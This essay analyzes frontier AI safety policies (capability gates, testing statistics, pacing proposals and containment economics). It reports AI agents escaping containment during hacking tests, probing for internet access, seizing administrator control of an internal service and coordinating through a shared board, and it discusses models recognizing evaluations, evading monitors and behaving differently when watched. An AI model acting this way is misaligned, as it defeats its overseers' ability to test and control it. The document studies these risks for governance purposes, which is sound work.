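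### From controlled ascent to company policy

Yudkowsky's 2001 improvement counter, which paged the programmers when a program was changing itself too fast, was part of a plan he called controlled ascent. Under this plan, an AI that could rewrite itself would become more capable in stages and slow down whenever its abilities got ahead of the work on its goals.

In the early 2010s Omohundro proposed "safe-AI scaffolding", in which researchers would start with AI systems so limited that people could prove them safe, then use those systems to design and check slightly more powerful ones. The limited systems would act like the wooden frame that supports a stone arch until the arch is complete and can carry itself. In 2014 Bostrom added the idea of tripwires, which are diagnostic tests, possibly run without the AI's knowledge, that would shut it down at signs of danger.

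In these proposals, a careful project would wait for the result of each check, and Omohundro wanted a mathematical proof at every stage. Nobody can supply such a proof for a large language model, so companies rely on tests and written arguments. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of a company safety policy in 2023 and that twelve developers have since published one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

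### The steps of a capability gate

The policies differ in wording, but a complete gate has five steps:

1. The developer names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon.
2. It tests the model at set intervals, measured in time or in growth of the model.
3. It compares the result with an alert level set below the threshold, which leaves a safety margin for progress before the next test.
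4. If the model has reached the alert level, the developer adds safeguards and checks that they work.
5. It then continues, restricts the model's use or stops.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can solve 80 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and sets the alert level at 50 percent. A model that scores 55 percent is still below the danger level, but the developer has to prepare because the next version might score 85. If models typically gain 40 points between tests, the 30-point margin between the two levels is too small. The margin has to be larger when models improve faster or when tests are further apart.

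### Three policies compared

The best-known policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google DeepMind uses. OpenAI distinguishes "High" capability, which makes known routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which opens new ones. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in April 2026.

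| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
| Training | Delays only under conditions that depend on competitors | Safeguards required at the Critical level | Adequate security for the weights required; other safeguards not required |
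| Internal use | Public risk analysis of models that pose significantly greater risks | Covers risks from misaligned models | Safeguards required for high-risk use, but only for research and misalignment levels |
| Release | Company weighs risks against benefits | Safeguards required at the High level | Full assessment before a new model's first release |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a safety group | An internal governance body |

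Each company makes the final decision itself. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the company justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with those from other developers. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report if the trust asks for a review, or if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits important information. The reviewer has 30 days to comment, so the review may arrive after the company has acted. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the framework's new governance section thin and finds little external accountability.

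The policies differ most on internal models. Google requires its full assessment only before a new model's first external release, although it says it manages risk throughout development. The research model behind most of OpenAI's July attack had never been released, so a rule like Google's would not have required the full assessment before that model received tools and tasks. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The analysis informs the public, but the company may already be using the model by then.

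The thresholds leave room for judgment. For automated research, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the rate of progress. Doubling means fitting two years of normal progress into one, so a normal gain of 9-fold a year would become 81-fold. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the second test is not met if progress is much faster than it would be without AI but other obstacles keep the overall rate constant. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it also means that AI could be doing most of the research before the strictest rules apply.

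### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's original commitment was the plainest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It then loosened parts of the policy in stages. The 2024 version dropped a required safety margin of six times the model's effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a written case that the model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explained that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance, and that the science was too immature to determine the right margin.

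Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures by itself. Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches their precautions. Most situations may fall between these two, with several companies close together and at least one of them less careful. In those cases the policy doesn't promise a delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly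 consider pausing.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. This is a serious argument, and the original promise took no account of what rivals did. But by Anthropic's own account, the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen. A promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before keeping it became hard.

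OpenAI's first framework, according to a summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, limited both development and deployment by level of risk. It allowed OpenAI to release only models that remained at "medium" risk or below after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI began to allow the release of more dangerous models with suitable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new text, welcomes its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that it sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

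OpenAI's framework still has one strict rule, which calls for a halt in development at the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Google also allows rivals' behavior to affect its decisions. It may judge its security adequate because it matches what others apply to similar models, or judge a release low-risk because comparable models are already available with few safeguards. One company's release of a poorly safeguarded model can therefore make it easier for another company to approve its own.

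### What the companies did at the gate

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a company holding back a finished model. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it withheld it from the general public because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Selected organizations received access so that they could repair their software first. The decision cost Anthropic sales and gave defenders time. The company's capability gate did not prompt it, since none of the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy concerns hacking. The case shows that a company may hold back a model when no rule requires it, but the lack of a rule also left Anthropic free to decide otherwise.

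The restriction also applied only to release. Anthropic could still use the model internally, and by June, when the Commerce Department issued its order, customers were already using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restricting release protects people from misuse of a model but does little to stop the model from attacking something during a test, as three of Anthropic's models had done by then without the company noticing.

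OpenAI's decisions in the summer of 2026 come closer to a gate on development. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in addition to the monitoring of training and evaluation. Astra work that met the strictest security requirements could continue, but much of the rest stayed paused until engineers had moved it to safer environments, starting with safety research.

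OpenAI therefore restricted Astra and stopped only part of the work. That fits its rule if the new requirements were strong enough for a Critical model, a judgment left to OpenAI itself. The timing is less reassuring, because the first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. The company slowed down after an escape, not after a test result alone. OpenAI has since released Astra models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that it had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

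Companies have kept some promises too. Anthropic now publishes goals and grades itself on them instead of making firm commitments. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months ahead of schedule. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, Anthropic activated part of its policy in November. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that opposes the race to superhuman AI, nevertheless condemned Anthropic for pursuing AI that can improve itself.

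OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to cover training as well as deployment. That would close the largest gap the July incident exposed, because earlier monitoring focused on training runs and internal use and left out some tests with tools.

### How often to test

From 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic thought the earlier three-month limit had made teams test often at the expense of testing well. The current version requires a risk report every three to six months.

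If effective compute grows g-fold a year, it takes 12 × ln 4 / ln g months to increase fourfold. The table also shows how long the abandoned sixfold margin would have lasted, and how much of that margin would remain if a model passed one test just below the alert level and reached that level soon afterward.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between fourfold tests | Time covered by a sixfold margin | Time left when the next test is due |
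|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| 24-fold | 5.2 months | 6.8 months | 1.5 months |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 1.1 months |

Growth could reach 24-fold in a year if algorithms became six times as efficient and the amount of computing grew fourfold. A developer whose next test showed that its model had passed the alert level would then have about six weeks to prepare safeguards. OpenAI was still moving work to more secure environments weeks after the July incident, so six weeks is tight even if a company stops other work. Without any margin, the model may cross the threshold itself between tests.

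Effective compute can also be a poor guide to when a test is due, because reinforcement learning can add hacking ability to a model months after its initial training. Agents in OpenAI's training runs began probing for internet access in May, and some had administrator control of an internal service by the end of June. A test every five months would not have interrupted this, but continuous monitoring might have.

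### How many clean runs are enough

The number of test runs matters as much as the interval. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found break-ins at real companies in 6 of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. If a model fails at that rate and each run is independent, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 65 percent chance of seeing no failures, calculated as (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000.

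To be 95 percent confident that a model's failure rate is below p, the developer needs n runs without a failure, where n is large enough that a model failing at rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of producing them. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p when p is small. A rate of one in 23,500 requires about 70,500 runs without a failure, and a rate of one in a million requires about 3 million. If one run fails, the developer needs more runs to support the same claim.

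Even after 70,500 runs without a failure, a model could still fail about 43 times in a million uses. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what a failure does. It would be a nuisance if 43 agents each scanned the wrong website, but if one agent copied its weights to an outside server, that may be impossible to undo.

The formula also assumes that one run does not affect another. In July, OpenAI's agents shared a message board, and a discovery by one agent helped hundreds of others. Testing agents separately would be a poor way to measure how often they fail together. The test tasks must also resemble the tasks the model will be given later, which is hard to arrange for abilities nobody has seen before.

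### When the model recognizes the test

Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 7,050 of the 70,500 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, so the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below one in 2,350, a limit ten times higher than all 70,500 runs would have supported. If the model recognizes every test, no number of runs is enough. The developer also doesn't know what percentage the model recognizes, because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has.

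A model that recognizes a test can also behave worse than it would in real use, because it may take risks in what it believes is a game. In either case, the test result doesn't predict how the model will behave when it thinks its actions count.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of both evaluation and training, and current methods of auditing their alignment to work less well (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

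### Abilities that tests miss

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test shows only that the model didn't do the task with the instructions, tools and budget it was given. In the container experiments by Marchand and colleagues, for example, models escaped more often when they had more computing power. Someone who stole the weights might put far more effort into getting results from the model than its developer did. Google tries to allow for this by giving models extra tools and computing power during its tests.

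Tests also become less informative as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Once a model solves almost every task in a set, its score no longer shows how far above the threshold it is. Harder tasks take longer to write, and they also take longer for the human experts whose attempts show testers how difficult the tasks are.

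A developer that can't show that a model lacks an ability can assume the model has it and test the safeguards instead. OpenAI did roughly this with Astra when it applied its strictest security on preliminary evidence. This is safer than waiting for certainty, but the developer then has to show that the container and monitoring would control a model with unmeasured abilities.

### Tests that need a container

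The July escapes happened during tests of hacking skill. To run such a test safely, developers need a container strong enough for the most dangerous result the test might produce, but they don't know how strong the container must be until they have run the test.

Omohundro's scaffolding offers a partial solution. Developers can use a model they have already studied to attack the container they plan to use for the next one, as OpenAI now does with its own models. If the old model can't escape and the new one is only slightly more capable, the container will probably hold long enough to run the first tests. Developers can also begin with short runs, few tools and no other agents, then relax these limits one at a time. OpenAI followed the same principle when it did smaller runs before its largest one.

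The reasoning fails when a model improves a lot in one step. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Anyone who had concluded from Sol's failures that the network would hold the next generation would have been wrong.

### The case for imperfect gates

Defenders of company policies can grant much of this and still think the policies worthwhile. Nobody requires proof that an aircraft will never crash. A gate makes a developer write down what could go wrong, look for evidence and make named people responsible for the decision. For weaker models, the argument for safety can be simple, because a system that can't carry out a long attack is unlikely to carry out a catastrophic one.

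Evidence can also come from ordinary use as well as staged tests. Ordinary use supplies many more runs than an evaluation team can, and doing real work for an engineer gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Google may use its own record of how much AI speeds up its research when it judges the thresholds for automated research. Monitoring during real use can catch failures too rare to appear in testing, though by then the model has passed at least one gate. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it is hiding something.

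Anthropic acknowledges that for very capable models, much of the evidence might be suspect, because AI would have produced it or could manipulate it. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point. Its August risk report includes a review by Claude of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it is weak evidence about whether Claude can be trusted.

Company policies were also a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI. Even a voluntary rule that a company can weaken may give legislators workable text for a binding law.

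"Verified control" can then be a limited but useful claim that one version of a model, with specified tools, container and monitoring, fails less often than a stated rate. The developer has to renew the claim when any of those conditions changes, and the claim depends on the assumption that the model behaves the same when it recognizes a test. It is much weaker than the mathematical proof Omohundro wanted at each stage, and it may be too weak to justify continuing with a model capable of irreversible harm.

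### Pacing the frontier

A gate that takes three months to pass gives little protection if companies build a new generation of AI every two months. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to help develop the means to pace automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed.

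Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) brought the idea wide attention in September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group might be able to take over the entire internet.

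His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, as bank supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, and other industry leaders soon backed a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

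Amodei stressed that pacing is not a halt. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and the pace of frontier development. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

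Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra time Amodei says he wants. Even that total overstates the delay, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Anthropic's voluntary step is best seen as a trial of the procedure.

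### What to measure

Any agreed limit needs a measure that works across companies. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures this, and a value of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely fragments of text. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities to emerge at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's reasoning monitors.

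Comparing companies is difficult because a model that needs fewer bits to encode each fragment of text may simply be using smaller fragments. If two models each need 100 bits to encode the same passage, but one divides it into 20 fragments and the other into 25, they score 5 and 4 bits per fragment although neither predicts the passage better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Measuring bits per character would remove this difference, but the scores would still be hard to compare because each company tests on its own private code.

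Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss excellent for research but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which the Chinese news site ifeng describes in detail in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached a limit first, though it scored 137 to o3's 149.

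A company could also deliberately raise its model's loss while barely reducing the model's ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but still be dangerous. They nevertheless consider the limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and would support it as one of several measures.

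Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. He would therefore also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testing how well models can evade monitoring comes closest to measuring control, but a model that can do so might also hide that ability from the test.

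Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that publicly downloadable models of equal perplexity, and so equal loss, still improved 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half at best, and possibly by less, because companies would probably put more effort into other ways of improving models.

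A different approach is to limit what companies do with their chips, which slows research without anyone having to measure how capable a model is. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computing and uses more to serve customers. Companies would log every job, and auditors would check the records. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but believe extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

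### The argument for a full halt

Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 delays the fall but doesn't prevent it, so he concludes, "You need to stop the car!" His argument depends on not knowing where the edge is, which is harder to tell when models can detect that they are being tested, when tests miss abilities, and when capabilities jump suddenly. Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same conclusion because they believe a first failure with a superhuman AI would leave no chance to try again. They want an international agreement that stops the development of more capable systems everywhere, because a halt in one country would leave others free to continue.

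Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, doesn't want to give up its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise.

The objection that a halt is infeasible also applies to much of his own plan. His third step requires rival governments to agree on limits and check each other's compliance. A total ban on larger training runs might be easier to verify than a speed limit, since inspectors would only need to detect whether such a run was taking place. But countries would have more incentive to cheat, because one that broke the ban could gain a lead while the others had stopped.

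Amodei's point that today's models are worth studying can support either side. Researchers could keep studying existing models during a halt, with more time to do it. Amodei could answer that some problems will appear only in more capable systems, so research on today's models might not carry over.

A halt also needs a rule for ending it, and the people applying that rule would have to rely on the same doubtful tests, and would lack the same proofs, as a company deciding whether to pass its own capability gate. When the evidence is inconclusive, a halt prevents anyone from training a more capable model until the evidence improves, whereas a waiting period lets training resume when the time is up.

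## What secure containment costs and who would pay for it

Whether a developer can afford secure containment depends largely on how long the AI must be contained. Isolating a new model for a few weeks of tests is an ordinary expense, but keeping it isolated for years while it does paid work is much harder, because isolation limits what the owner can sell. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely, but hopes a good protocol will give researchers a little more time to find a lasting solution.

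In both cases the developer pays for equipment and staff, loses some of the system's usefulness, and risks falling behind its rivals. Equipment and staff are the easiest of these costs to estimate, and for a short test they are probably not the largest.

### Equipment and staff

Frontier computing is expensive even without added security. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at $3 billion to $5 billion, and that of a one-gigawatt data center at nearly $40 billion. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a data center of that size at $35 billion to $60 billion, plus about $1 billion a year to run it.

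A proposal published by the Institute for Progress calls for government-owned data centers that meet RAND's security level 5, and estimates that full-scale ones would cost tens of billions of dollars. But an ordinary data center of that size also costs tens of billions, so the estimate doesn't show how much the security adds. If we assume, for illustration, that security adds 10 percent to the cost of a $40 billion site, the extra cost would be $4 billion.

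IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that companies are already planning hundreds of billions of dollars a year in new construction. The group behind the draft SL5 standard wants companies to do the slow work early, so that they could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. A company that follows this plan pays for some preparations it may never use, but without them it may have to wait years for a secure building when it needs one.

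Guards and supervisors cost little by comparison. The draft standard requires two people in the secure area around the clock, which takes 8.4 full-time staff, since each post must be filled 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, the total would be about $4 million, less than half a percent of the running costs of a gigawatt site. Recruitment may be a bigger problem than salaries, since skilled AI researchers are scarce and some may prefer an employer that lets them work from home.

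Outside checks are also cheap on this scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The most thorough audits, with continuous access and specialized technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year.

### The price of a few weeks

A sealed test also uses chips that could be doing other work. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates, with a considerable margin of error, that a data center rented out at current on-demand prices pays for itself in about a year. At that rate, a $4 billion cluster of 100,000 GPUs could earn about $11 million a day. Setting aside 1,000 of those GPUs for a three-week test would cost about $2.3 million in lost rent. Leaving the whole cluster idle for that long would cost about $230 million, but a company would normally find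 other work for most of the chips.

Such tests become easier to afford as training budgets grow. RAND cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an estimate of $41 million. A sealed test costing $10 million would have added between 13 and 24 percent to that cost. It would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, and *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts that the largest runs will cost more than that by 2027.

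Delay can cost far more than the test itself. Suppose a company expects its next model to bring in an extra $1 billion a month. Holding the model back for three weeks then costs about $700 million in sales, some 300 times the lost rent on the 1,000 GPUs. The company may also lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. If every company had to run the same test, each would still earn the money later, but none would lose customers to a rival that skipped it. Any frontier developer can afford a short sealed test, and most of the resistance to it is about competition.

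### Why owners open the box

After the tests, a contained system has to be worth what it costs to run. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites that would protect finished models at level 5. RAND says developers could build these sites now with proven technology, including data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. But it says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the sites unsuitable for general use. A customer who wants an agent to book travel or repair a live website, for example, could not use one. RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

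The economic argument against containment is that an AI serves its owner better when it can act freely than when it can only answer questions. The owner therefore always has a reason to give it more access. The pressure is greatest when speed matters or the owner is desperate. An army losing a war, for example, might release a dangerous system because a small chance of victory seems better than certain defeat.

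The essayist Gwern makes the most detailed version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information and leaves people to decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts for itself. Gwern writes that "autonomous agent AIs are what we and the free market want". Drivers, for example, would rather arrive without having to drive than be given directions.

Human approval also limits how much a company gains from a faster AI. Suppose an agent spends an hour writing a program and an engineer spends another hour checking it. If a new model works ten times as fast, the total falls only from 120 minutes to 66, and even an instantaneous model could not bring it below 60. As the AI gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the time, and the company is more tempted to drop it.

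Gwern adds that acting makes an AI more intelligent as well as more useful, because it can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and use outside software. He gives a short proof that an agent does at least as well as a tool, since it can match the tool by declining to act and do better when acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. It also compares only performance, whereas an owner has to subtract any damage the agent does.

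Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same motive in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of their book's online supplement. They write that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

### How much access useful agents need

The market has largely developed as Gwern predicted. IFP's proposal cites claims by Google and Microsoft that AI wrote as much as 30 percent of their code. By late 2026, agents were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

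But programming also shows that an agent can be valuable without unrestricted access. It can work on a copy of the code inside a sandbox, and its changes reach the real product only if they pass automatic tests and engineers approve them. Many arrangements fall between only giving advice and acting with complete freedom. Trading programs, for example, buy and sell without waiting for a person, but their owners limit what they may trade and how much they may lose.

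The limits matter to the owners themselves. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. He uses it to show that trading firms can't keep many people in the loop and stay competitive, and that the few who remain may be too slow to stop a disaster. A company might reasonably remove the human reviewer but keep an automatic limit on losses.

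Thiergart and colleagues challenge the economic argument more directly. They expect that as AI takes over AI research, more of a frontier model's value will come from research inside the company than from serving customers. Their sealed network is meant for that stage. The model would help design its successor and make scientific discoveries without customers or an internet connection. Its owner could sell the discoveries instead of access to the model.

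Some kinds of work suit this arrangement well. A computer can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever wrote it, and a proposed drug has to go through trials whether a person or an AI suggested it. Software is more difficult because reviewers can miss a fault in a large program. Designing the next AI model is the hardest case, since a flaw in the design could affect everything that model later does. AI design research may bring in enough money to pay for a sealed system, but its outputs are the ones that most need checking.

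Competition also reduces the value of a seal. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. If a company seals its best model and a year later a rival sells an equally capable one with full internet access, the seal no longer keeps that capability from the public. The company then has less reason to keep paying for the seal, unless its own model is dangerous in some way the rival's isn't.

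### When containment pays for itself

The opposing case starts with basic protection, which adds almost no cost because sandboxes and virtual machines are already standard products. A RAND study of how to protect the methods behind AI systems found that the measures at its lower security levels closely match industry best practice, which most frontier developers may already follow.

But escapes are expensive for the company responsible. If a $4 billion cluster sat idle for two weeks, the length of OpenAI's pause last summer, the lost rent would be about $150 million, more than 60 times the cost of the three-week sealed test on 1,000 GPUs. The company would also pay for the investigation and repairs, and its staff would have less time for new models.

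Customers have their own reasons to care about containment. A hospital that lets an agent read patient records needs to know that the agent can't send them elsewhere. IAPS argues that a common security standard for AI data centers would let companies prove their level of protection to customers, investors and insurers. This is a prediction, and IAPS notes that no such standard exists. Without one, buyers can't easily tell how strong a container is, so they have little reason to pay more for a stronger one.

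These arguments are convincing for cheap containers and for failures that hurt the company itself, but weaker for the most secure designs. In 2024, RAND warned that if AI advanced rapidly, adequate security would require investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". A company might buy enough protection to avoid embarrassment but far less than a catastrophic risk would justify.

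### Reactors and high-containment laboratories

Nuclear power plants and laboratories that handle deadly viruses show that people will do valuable work under expensive safety rules. In the highest-containment laboratories, researchers wear suits with their own air supply, filters clean the air that leaves the building, and staff decontaminate all waste. Regulators impose these precautions on every laboratory in the country, and nobody accepts the possibility that a rival might skip them as a reason to do the same. Governments pay for much of the research. The same could be true of AI if the rules applied to every developer.

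The comparison with reactors fails because containing a reactor makes its electricity more expensive but no less useful. An AI's product is its answers and actions, so limiting what comes out also limits what the customer gets. A virus laboratory is a slightly closer comparison, because it produces knowledge that someone could misuse, but its researchers gain nothing by letting the virus out, whereas the owner of an AI often gains by giving it more access.

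An AI's container also goes out of date faster than a laboratory's. A laboratory filter that worked last year will probably work this year if somebody maintains it, but an AI container may need replacing with each new model, which would make it a recurring cost.

Expensive rules also don't guarantee that someone will pay for maintenance. In 2007, the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease, a serious illness of cattle, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains. A public institute and a private vaccine company shared the site. An independent review found that people had worried about the old pipes for years, but that the institute, the company and the responsible ministry had held long discussions without finding the money to replace them.

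### A container worth building that nobody buys

The same problem can arise when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose a secure container costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point. A disaster would cost the company $50 billion, so the container saves it only $0.5 billion on average, and the company declines to buy it. But the same disaster would cost society as a whole $1 trillion, so the container is worth an average of $10 billion to society, five times its price.

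These numbers are illustrative, but IFP and IAPS identify the same gap in real security spending. IFP gives the example of a foreign government that plants a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in wartime. The weakness doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little reason to look for it. IFP adds that a company that spends heavily on security puts itself at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

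Policy can change the company's decision in several ways. The table below uses the same assumptions as the example and includes only the company's own gains and losses.

| Arrangement | Value of the container to the company | What the company pays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | −$1.5 billion |
| Full liability, but the company has only $100 billion to lose | $1 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
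| Compulsory insurance for $300 billion of harm to others | $3.5 billion | $2 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Subsidy of $1.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| Five companies share one container | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | +$0.1 billion |

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but only up to what it owns. A company with $100 billion to lose will treat a trillion-dollar disaster as a $100 billion one. Liability would give it enough reason to build the container only if it had at least $200 billion to lose.

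Under compulsory insurance, by contrast, the company pays before anything goes wrong. If the insurer lowers the premium to match the lower risk, the container saves the company $3 billion in premiums. But few insurers could pay out $300 billion, and insurers have no history of AI disasters to help them calculate a fair price. The nuclear industry had a similar problem. American law has capped the liability of nuclear operators since 1957. It now requires about $500 million of private insurance for each large plant, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Victims bear any cost beyond the cap unless the government covers it.

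A subsidy shifts part of the cost to taxpayers, who also receive most of the benefit. In the example, they pay $1.6 billion for protection worth about $9.5 billion to everyone except the company. They might reasonably object to subsidizing some of the world's richest companies. A government could instead require the container. The company would still lose $1.5 billion, but its domestic rivals would face the same cost and couldn't undercut it.

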